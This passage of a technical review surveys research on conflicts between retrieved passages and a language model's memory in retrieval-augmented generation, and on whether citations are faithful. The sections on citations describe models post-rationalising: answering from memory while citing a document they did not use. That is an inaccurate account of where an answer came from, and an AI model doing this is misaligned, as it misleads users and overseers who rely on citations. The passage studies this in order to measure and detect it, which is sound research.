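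A low ratio can also mean that the generator never memorized the answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. When the question was who wrote a book, smaller models almost never gave the true answer. For GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, this doesn't show that the prompt overrode memory, because they also named the right author 0% of the time without a false statement. The test therefore has to include the generator's answers without passages.

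### Swapped names and rewritten passages

Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and created conflicts by replacing every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer, usually of the same type. One edited passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The generator was T5, which they had trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage.

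After training on Natural Questions, T5 rarely gave the passage's new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and in up to 75% after training on a set of news questions. Many other answers matched neither. On held-out questions, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% when the answers also appeared in the training set, but only 1.5% when they did not appear there. For answers seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

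T5 also relied more on memory in the test when Longpre and colleagues had trained it on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. This happened even though the test passages always contained an answer, so a weak retriever during training can produce a generator that later ignores good passages. Training on some of the edited passages brought the ratio close to zero.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, objected that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage still supporting the old answer. If London replaces Washington D.C. in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. The model can resist such a passage simply because it makes little sense.

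They therefore had ChatGPT write passages from scratch. They first asked each model for an answer and a supporting explanation, then chose a contradictory answer and had ChatGPT invent evidence for it. A separate model checked that each text supported its answer. They discarded questions where the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, since its memory was evidently not firm. Each model then chose between its earlier answer, the contradictory answer and "Uncertain".

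On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous entities, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9% when given two invented passages and no opposing ones. The highest ratio among the eight models was 15.8%. When the passages used swapped names instead, the same models answered from memory far more often, particularly the commercial ones. Newer models are therefore not simply more willing to follow any passage.

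When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for each answer, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4% and ChatGPT's to 43.0%. The researchers call this a strong confirmation bias, but a model with no preference would score 50%, and most of the eight models were within nine points of that on PopQA. The bias is easier to see with two passages for each answer, where the ratios ran from 53.9% to 75.7%. Passage order also had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

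The effect of a passage's coherence is hard to separate from the effect of its length. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer. But in Pythia-2.8B, placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question also raised the share of false answers, from 29% to 93%. In Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of filler often had the opposite effect. A tester comparing a short edit with a long rewritten passage should therefore add neutral text to the short one as a control.

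### How firmly the generator holds its answer

A single answer doesn't show how firm a model's memory is. A model that answers 2014 once might do so every time, or it might answer 2016 just as often. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by sampling 100 responses per question, using 20 different wordings. If most responses are invalid, or the answers look like random guesses, the method records that the model lacks the knowledge. Otherwise, it uses statistical tests to find the most probable answer, or answers if there is a tie.

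This gives five possible results. The model may consistently favour the right answer, consistently favour a wrong one, be tied between answers that include the right one, be tied between wrong answers, or have no usable knowledge. Ordinary entropy can be nearly the same whether the model is tied or favours one answer. For example, probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 over three answers have almost the same entropy as 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 (about 1.37 bits), but only the first set has a tie for the top answer.

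The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on two medical and two general question sets. The passages always supported the true answer, so the experiment measured whether a passage can correct or strengthen a model's memory. It generally could, as the share of questions with a consistently correct answer rose for every model. The gaps between large and small models also narrowed. In some cases, however, a passage left a model guessing. The researchers think long contexts caused this.

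They then looked for features of passages that predicted a successful correction. Length was among the most important, whatever the model's initial state. The pattern was different when the model's memory was consistently wrong, which suggests that passages that help when the model is uncertain may not correct a consistent error. Summarising passages based on these findings and making them look more credible raised the rate of successful updates by 4.3% on average, a small improvement for a method that rewrites every passage.

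Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, approached firmness through fame, on the assumption that models saw facts about popular entities more often in training. He took 450 PopQA questions and gave five recent models a one-sentence false answer. In a second set-up, the model first gave its own answer, and the next message said that a new source disagreed and stated the false one. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false statement:

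| Model | Statement alone | After the model's own answer, obscure entities | After the model's own answer, famous entities | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

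Fame made almost no difference for most models when the statement came alone, but it made a clear difference once the model had already given an answer, except with Gemini. For the commercial models, a prompt reminding the model of its earlier answer had much less effect than a real earlier turn in the conversation. In a retrieval system, the first column is closest to a single question with one passage, and the next two are closer to a follow-up message in a chat.

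Fouilhé and colleagues found that when a passage contradicted a country's true capital, models tended to keep the true answer if the country was frequently mentioned. The pattern was clear in only 17 of 31 models, however, and vanished in Qwen3-32B, the largest. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Overall, larger models answered from memory more often. Further training after the first stage had no consistent effect, lowering the share of answers from memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raising it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

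How often a fact changes may also affect how easily a passage overrides the model's memory of it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote by Augenstein (2025), describes tests by her group in which passages overrode memory of unchanging facts more easily than memory of facts that change regularly. This is unfortunate because developers add retrieval largely to keep changing facts current. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata entry. But his questions mostly concerned stable facts about films and books, where edits rarely mean that the fact itself has changed.

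### What the task asks for

Most conflict experiments treat following the passage as correct and count every answer from memory as an error. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the underlying facts the same. They started with questions that had at least two documented answers and found the one each model consistently gave. Another documented answer, supported by a real passage, served as the plausible contradiction. GPT-4o then rewrote a passage to support a silly answer, which served as the implausible one. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

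The tasks included copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, and reporting both views. In another task, the model received two conflicting passages with no instruction about which to prefer and had to explain the disagreement. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Conflicts between passage and memory hardly affected copying. When the task was to answer only from the passage, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted their memory, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points with implausible passages. Answering only from memory was harder still. GPT-5.2 repeated its own earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage gave a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. The plausible alternative was also a documented answer,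 so switching to it breaks the instruction but may not be bad judgment about the facts.

Plausibility therefore matters most when the model is supposed to disregard the passage. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect with absurd edits. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

The same conflict can distort evaluation. Many developers use a language model to judge whether an answer matches a reference, so scores in a conflict experiment may reflect the judge's memory as well as the generator's. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other on 50 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, an answer correctly reproduced a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache,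 and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

Jeripity Venkata found that models followed instructions much more closely. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false statement 100% of the time. This is probably because his document was a single sentence that repeated the question's wording and filled in the answer, so the task was close to copying. The passages in *Task Matters* needed more interpretation. His instruction to use memory also warned the model about errors, which may be why GPT-5.5 kept to its own answers much more consistently than GPT-5.2 had. The warning is easy to add to a prompt, but it worked poorly on the two open models.

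Smaller changes in wording also affect how often a model answers from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared several ways of asking for the same capital, including a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course". In Qwen3-14B, the choice of wording alone changed the share of memory answers by up to 95 percentage points. A result from one prompt template is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave under another.

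### Why models look both stubborn and credulous

| Study | How the passage contradicts memory | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Swapped name in an otherwise unchanged passage | Answer from one passage | Often keeps the old answer or gives a third one |
| Xie and colleagues | Invented, coherent passages | Choose from the evidence | Follows memory in 2 to 16% of decided answers on PopQA |
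| Xie and colleagues | The same, with equal evidence for memory | Choose from the evidence | Leans towards memory with two passages on each side |
| Sun and colleagues | Plausible or silly passages | Depends on the task | Memory interferes when the passage should win, and the passage when memory should |
| Jeripity Venkata | One false sentence | Answer, with or without an instruction | Follows it 6 to 100% of the time |

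Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies seem to contradict each other only because they examined different situations. If the model sees a single document, the quality of that document determines the outcome. If the model's own answer is also an option, the strength of its memory becomes important. An instruction about which source to use can override both. The framework fits the results well, but his experiments didn't compare coherent and incoherent documents, and the evidence on coherence comes mainly from Xie and colleagues.

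However, most models followed nearly all of his false statements even though the statements had no supporting detail. So a passage doesn't have to be persuasive to override a model's memory. It may be enough that nothing in the passage visibly conflicts with the false answer.

The number of passages also affects how often a model answers from memory. According to Jeripity Venkata, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that a reader given 50 to 100 passages did so less than 3.6% of the time. But a model can take its answers from the passages without checking whether the passages support them. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that when Chen and colleagues, in the same work, altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer, the models largely ignored the changes and still gave a candidate name from the text.

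An irrelevant passage can also stop a model from giving an answer it remembers, even if the passage doesn't contradict that answer. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage on questions for which it had a firm answer. It repeated that answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama2-7B picked an answer based on the irrelevant text 92.4% of the time. The researchers wanted models to abstain here, so they counted ChatGPT's behaviour as a success. But if a retriever often returns passages like passage A in the museum example, the system could fail to answer many questions that the model would have answered from memory.

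### Whether the results hold for real documents

Artificial conflicts give the tester control, but an ordinary retriever rarely returns a passage edited to replace one name with another, such as Germany with Taiwan. Augenstein summarises her group's work on DRUID, a collection of claims paired with evidence from the web. Conflicts with the model's memory were rare there, and models resisted the evidence less than artificial tests had suggested. The models made more use of passages similar to the claim and of pages by fact-checkers, which tend to be direct and assertive. They were less faithful to long passages, but no single feature reliably predicted failure.

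According to Sun and colleagues, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models given real documents corrected their answers more reliably than expected from artificial tests. However, a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing. In the museum example, a generator whose old answer was 2014 could keep it after reading a passage that gives 2017 as the opening year but also mentions that building work began in 2014. Swapped-name tests can't detect this because the editor removes every mention of the original answer.

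Fluency, plausibility and instructions probably affect real systems in the same direction as in the artificial tests, but a memorisation ratio of 9% on invented passages doesn't predict how often a product will ignore its sources. How often conflicts occur also depends on the collection. A model has no memory of a firm's private contracts, but recent laws and prices will often contradict what it remembers. A builder can estimate the rate of conflict by comparing the answers the generator gives without passages with those the collection supports.

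### What happens inside the model

Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, partly determine whether the model follows its memory or the passage. Sun and colleagues describe a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), who identified some heads that mainly promote answers from memory and others that mainly promote answers from the context, and steered the model by disabling or altering some of them. This suggests that a simple fix would be to turn off the memory heads whenever the model should follow the passage.

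Later evidence makes that fix look unreliable. Li and colleagues (2025), whose work Fouilhé and colleagues summarise, found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly, so a head that promotes memory with one passage may promote the context with another. They also found that the combined effect of several interventions isn't the sum of their separate effects. The labels "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe what a head does on a given kind of prompt rather than a fixed function.

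Researchers agree more on where in the network the choice becomes visible. Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's state into token probabilities and compared those of the memorised answer with those of the answer in the prompt. In every model family they tested, the two separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

Entropy neurons, a small group in the final layer, also affect how a model handles such contradictions. They change how concentrated the output probabilities are, with only a moderate effect on which tokens rank highest. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the context. They gave models prompts in which a false statement precedes an unfinished repeat of the same sentence, and fixed the neurons at their average activation. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of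 other neurons.

In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, disabling 12 entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more than disabling nearly any of the random sets of neurons did, and the changes were mostly towards the context. But the effect was tiny. Of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory, 2.5% moved to the context, compared with 0.3% in the control. Of the answers from memory, 0.4% did, compared with 0.2%. This is decent evidence that these neurons reduce copying from the context, but they clearly don't determine the answer in most conflicts.

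### A theory of benefit and detriment for each token

A passage may help with one token of an answer and harm the next. In *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to work out, without knowing the right answer, when a passage does more good than harm. They treat the prediction as a blend of the model's general knowledge and the retrieved texts. In their formulation, the model implicitly infers a hidden concept *z* that shapes what comes next, and a special concept *z*\* represents what the retrieved texts have in common.

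The balance between the sources depends on a difference of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\text{KL}\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid z)\big)}_{\text{benefit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid z^*)\big)}_{\text{detriment}}$$

Here *r* is a retrieved passage, *p*_R is the distribution of the retrieved texts and *p* is the model's own. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another, and is zero if they are identical. The benefit term is large when the passage contains information the model wouldn't have predicted from its general knowledge. The detriment term is large when the model still predicts the passage poorly after inferring its concept, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge.

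Neither term is easy to compute directly, so they derive an approximate test from three predictions for the next token *x*ᵢ, given the text so far:

$$D = \lVert p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}) - p_R(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \rVert_1 \qquad M = \lVert p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}) - p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \rVert_1$$

*R* is the list of retrieved passages, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. *D* is the distance between the model's prediction with the passages and the prediction from the passages alone. *M* is the distance between the model's predictions with and without the passages. If *D* is smaller than *M*, the passages' benefit outweighs their detriment.

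Suppose the museum's opening year could only be 2014 or 2017. The model without passages gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the passages alone give 0.1 and 0.9, and the model with passages gives 0.3 and 0.7. *D* is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and *M* is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the rule accepts 2017. Now suppose the model without passages gives 0.52 and 0.48, the passages alone give 0.05 and 0.95, and the model with passages gives 0.45 and 0.55. *D* is 0.8 and *M* is only 0.14, so the rule returns to 2014, although the model with passages gives 2017 a slightly higher probability.

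The researchers built this rule into a method called Tok-RAG, which runs the model with and without passages in parallel and applies the rule when the two runs produce different tokens. It estimates the passages' own prediction from the model's attention and word vectors, and compares averaged word vectors instead of computing *D* and *M* exactly. With LLaMA-2-7B on TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 53.5% when every passage was a distractor, and from 81.9% to 85.7% when none was. The method needs no extra training, but it increased the average running time from 1.95 to 2.24 seconds.

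The method was less successful at picking the better token. AUC here is the chance that it scores a random case where the passage helped above a random case where the passage hurt, so guessing would give 50%. On Natural Questions, the AUC was 70.5% for LLaMA-2-7B but only 58.5% for Mistral-7B and 57.9% for OPT-6.7B.

The theory's weak point is that its terms for benefit and harm don't depend on whether the passage is true. Both true and false passages can surprise the model, so surprise is a benefit only if the passage is accurate. Likewise, resistance indicates harm only if the model's memory tends to be right. In the first museum calculation, the rule accepts 2017 whether or not the wing opened that year. Tok-RAG uses the strength of the passage's influence as a stand-in for its truth. This seems to work reasonably well against distractors, but there is less reason to expect it to work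 against a fluent passage with a wrong date.

### When the generator should follow the passage

The right choice depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose that for a certain kind of question the generator's memory is right 70% of the time and the retrieved passage 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree, and one of them is right. The passage is right and memory wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while memory is right and the passage wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The passage therefore wins with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. With *p* for the passage's reliability and *m* for memory's, the general formula is:

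$$P(\text{passage right} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + m(1-p)}$$

If the passage is right only 60% of the time, the two products are 0.18 and 0.28, and the memory is correct with probability 0.61. A fixed rule to trust one side is therefore wrong. Telling the generator always to follow the passage makes its answers more accurate when the collection is well kept and less accurate when it is poor.

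Assuming that errors in memory and in the passage are independent affects the numbers but not which source the generator should favor. If the two tend to share errors, for example because the model learned from the same faulty web page the passage came from, they agree in those cases and there is no conflict. When they do conflict, the source that is right more often overall is still right more often. If both can be wrong in different ways, neither is right in some conflicts, and the generator should sometimes abstain.

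Reliability also varies from question to question. Suppose the passage is right 80% of the time. If the generator remembers a famous fact correctly 95% of the time, it should usually keep its remembered answer in a conflict, since that answer is the correct one with probability 0.83. For an obscure fact that it gets right 30% of the time, the passage is correct with probability 0.90. In the original example, always following the passage gives 80% accuracy over all questions, but a generator that always picked the right side of a conflict would reach 94%.

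Using a prompt that reminded each model of its earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata found that Llama 4 Maverick followed a false statement on 83.0% of the questions it had originally answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 98.3% and 98.2%, so whether its original answer was right made almost no difference. If these rates also held for true passages, and a model that didn't follow the passage kept its own answer, a generator with Llama's rates would be right in about 68% of conflicts when the passage is right in 63% of them. One with GPT-5.5's rates would be right in about 63%. If the passage is right in only 39% of conflicts, the figures would be 59% and 40%.

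All of his statements were false, so a model that ignored every document would have got a perfect score for resistance. The passages in *KScope* were all supportive, so a model that accepted everything would have done well there. A builder needs one test that mixes false and supportive passages in roughly the same proportion as the real collection.

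## Tracing which passages an answer rests on

When a retrieved passage and the generator's memory give different answers, which is called a knowledge conflict, the generator's answer shows which one it used. Usually the two agree, and the wording of the answer doesn't show its source. A reader can check whether the answer is true and whether the cited passage supports it, but finding out whether the answer is faithful, meaning that the generator produced it from that passage, takes an experiment.

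For a simple fact, a reader may be satisfied with a passage that supports the answer, even if the system didn't use it. But a system that answers from memory may keep giving the old answer after someone corrects the document. In law and medicine, readers may also be unable to judge a difficult source themselves, so they rely on the citation as a sign that the system used that source.

### Citations added after the fact

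*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document names Berlin as the capital, and another is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the citation is correct whether the model read the answer there or remembered it. The paper calls it post-rationalisation when a model remembers an answer and then finds a document to cite for it. A reader would notice a problem only if the model also cited the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

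Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the cited document had a causal effect on the statement. Nobody can observe that effect directly, but a tester can check its consequences. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least what the model bases it on. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

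Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for retrieval-augmented answers. They took a short phrase that the model had written with a citation, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to another document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

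These rates have no control, so they don't show how often the model would have cited the same documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with four-word phrases and subtracted the rate without the phrase. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the rate without the phrase is zero, since deleting the phrase restores the original prompt. The phrase attracted the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a dataset of web texts.

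The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90% with the phrase and 100% without it. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the rate was 11 to 20%.

In one of their examples, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt. This is good evidence that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but little evidence of where the answer came from. The model could have recalled the answer from memory, or read it in the article and then picked a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the added words are in the passage, so citing it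 could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. This is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on citations, but the study could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

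In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to see how it decides whether to cite. They ran each question once with a sentence that answered it and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences.

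This suggests that a model's citations can come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces its answer. But the two sentences in each pair differed mainly in the names they contained, so a name match was the easiest thing for the experiment to detect. If the same pattern holds for longer passages, a generator in the museum example could easily cite passage A, which repeats the question's words but has no date.

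### Changing a fact in the cited passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) edited the passages, as in the swapped-name tests. They chose a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it in the passages with a false one. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory. In one case the edited passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

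Among the claims that the test could classify, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest tested (14 billion). It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same rate as other claims.

Small details of the editing had a large effect on these rates. At first the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so the original year could still appear in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also higher for larger changes, at 4.6% with dates two to five years off and 16.3% with dates 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures how often a model sensibly rejects implausible dates.

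In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer that included both the edited value and the one learned in training, with a warning that the source looked wrong. The researchers counted these answers as following the passage.

The test creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory, which limits what it shows about ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the claims without any passages. When the passages contradicted those claims, it followed the passages in 191 cases and its memory in 29. This shows that the model would usually give way to a contradicting passage, but not which source it had used when both agreed. If either was enough to produce the answer, there may be no single source. For a builder, the 29 cases (about 13%) give an estimate of how often the system would keep an old figure after someone changed it in the collection,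 possibly while citing the corrected document.

### Removing passages and comparing the answer

A more general approach is to remove passages and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Suppose the generator receives passages A and B from the museum example. The answer's likelihood is 0.10 with neither passage, 0.10 with A alone, 0.80 with B alone and 0.70 with both, because A slightly distracts the generator. The leave-one-out method removes one passage at a time and scores it by how much the likelihood falls. Removing B lowers the likelihood from 0.70 to 0.10, so B scores 0.60. Removing A raises it from 0.70 to 0.80, so A scores −0.10.

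Scoring each passage by how much the answer's likelihood changes when it is removed fails when passages repeat each other. If the prompt contained two copies of passage B and either was enough for a likelihood of 0.80, removing one would leave the likelihood unchanged. Both copies would score zero even though the answer depends on them.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, handle repetition better. They measure what each passage adds to every possible set of the others:

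$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*D* is the set of *n* passages, *S* is a subset without passage *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the answer likelihood when the prompt contains the passages in *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly those passages come before *i* in a random order. With two passages there are only two orders:

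| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| Average | −0.05 | 0.65 |

The two values add up to 0.60, the total gain from adding both passages. Two identical copies of B would each get 0.35 instead of zero.

When there is no reference answer, the calculation uses the answer the generator gave. A high value then means that the passage made this answer more likely, whether or not the answer was right. If the generator took the wrong date from passage C, passage C would get a high value.

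Both methods measure a passage's contribution, which may not show where the answer came from. If a generator already gives the right date a probability of 0.95 from memory, passage B on its own can raise that probability by at most 0.05, even if the generator copies the date from it.

Abbas and colleagues tested how well such scores identify the claims that their editing test had traced to memory. They used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance level. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite, a published method that estimates each passage's effect from many random removals, reached 0.51 on the only model they tried it with. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number itself with and without the passages worked better, reaching 0.70 to 0.88.

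Even this better signal mostly shows whether the model had already learned the number. When the researchers used it to flag suspicious claims, at most 45% of the flags were correct. They also gave the detector the number to examine, information a deployed system wouldn't have.

### Comparing what the retriever and the generator rely on

Randl and colleagues' RAG-E framework combines attribution for the retriever and the generator. For the generator, it uses Shapley values. It keeps the generator's original answer fixed, computes the probability of each token with different sets of passages in the prompt, and averages each passage's Shapley values over all tokens. Ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so RAG-E estimates the values from a sample of 100. It pairs each sampled subset with the passages left out of it, and averages many estimates to make the result more stable.

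For the retriever, they use integrated gradients, which attribute its similarity score to individual tokens. The method starts from a neutral version of the text, in which a token for unknown words replaces every ordinary token, and moves towards the real text in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the score *s* responds to each token:

$$\beta_i = (\varphi_i - \varphi_i^{0}) \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial s}{\partial \varphi_i}$$

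Here φᵢ is the vector of token *i* in the real text, φᵢ⁰ is its neutral replacement, and *L* is the number of steps (100 in RAG-E). The attributions of all tokens add up to roughly the difference between the real text's score and the neutral text's score.

The researchers applied this to two dense retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2. On PopQA, 99% of the question's words were among the more influential half of the document's tokens for DRAGON, but only 30% were for Arctic Embed 2. The evidence that dense retrievers rely largely on shared keywords is therefore much stronger for DRAGON.

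Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B then received the top ten passages in the retriever's order. The questions came from PopQA; QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers; and TC, a TREC collection with passage relevance judgments. The table shows how often the retriever's top passage was not among the three most important to the generator. Each range spans the results for the two retrievers.

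| Question set | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 76.5–77.5% | 72.0–74.5% | 40.5–41.5% |
| TC | 34.0–40.0% | 32.0–35.0% | 45.0–47.0% |
| QAMPARI | 23.0–28.0% | 16.0–21.0% | 38.0–41.0% |

The researchers call this wasted retrieval. They also counted how often the passage most important to the generator was outside the retriever's top three, which they call noise distraction. This happened for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions, with a similar pattern across models and question sets.

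A random ordering of ten passages would put the top one outside the first three 70% of the time, so Llama and Qwen are slightly above chance on PopQA. This is possibly because no passage contributed much to some answers, which would leave the generator's ranking mostly to noise. "Ignored" is also a strong word for a passage ranked fourth out of ten.

Randl and colleagues summarise the agreement with a metric called WARG (weighted attribution-relevance gap). The generators tended to give a few passages high attributions and the rest low ones, so WARG uses a threshold to pick out the important passages. With ten passages, the threshold is about 15% of the positive attributions. WARG is high when the important passages are near the top of the retriever's ranking and can be negative when they are near the bottom. An earlier version of the work defined WARG in the opposite direction, as one minus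 the overlap of the two rankings, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

The researchers checked the WARG metric by mixing five retrieved passages with five random ones. When the retrieved passages came first, WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76. When the random ones came first and the researchers treated them as the top-ranked passages, WARG was between −0.49 and −0.15. In both cases, it separated agreement from disagreement more clearly than ordinary correlation coefficients did.

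### Whether ignoring the top passage is a fault

A generator that relies on passage B in the museum example is right to depart from the ranking. With a cut-off of one passage instead of three, RAG-E would still record both wasted retrieval and noise distraction. The counts show a disagreement without showing which part was wrong, and for that someone has to check which passages contain the answer:

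| | The generator relies on a passage with the answer | The generator relies on a passage without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The top passage has the answer** | Usually harmless, since both passages would do | The generator made a poor choice |
| **The top passage lacks the answer** | The generator corrected the ranking | The ranking was poor and the generator did not correct it |

The results suggest that not all disagreements between generator and retriever are corrections of a poor ranking. On PopQA, with the same retriever and the same ten passages, Gemma departed from the ranking about half as often as Llama did. If a poor ranking were the only cause, the generators should differ much less. But Gemma doesn't follow rankings more closely on every dataset, since it departed from them more often than the other two generators on QAMPARI and TC.

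Agreement tends to accompany correct answers. Among answers that contained a correct label, high WARG scores were more than twice as common as low ones on PopQA and more than four times as common on QAMPARI. Easy questions probably explain part of this, because the retriever ranks a clear answer first and the generator has little difficulty using it. WARG is therefore a reasonable way to choose which answers to inspect. Randl and colleagues also suggest using it as a training signal, which seems riskier, because a generator could raise its score by relying on the top passage even when the retriever is wrong.

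### Automatic faithfulness scores

Evaluation libraries such as Ragas and DeepEval offer a score called faithfulness, for which a language model checks the answer's claims against the passages. Despite its name, the score measures whether the passages support the answer, not whether the generator used them.

The score depends on how the judge treats claims that the passages don't mention. Suppose an answer makes four claims, and the passages support three but don't mention the fourth. If the judge requires support, the answer scores 0.75. If the judge only looks for contradictions, it scores 1. With no passages, the same answer would score 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

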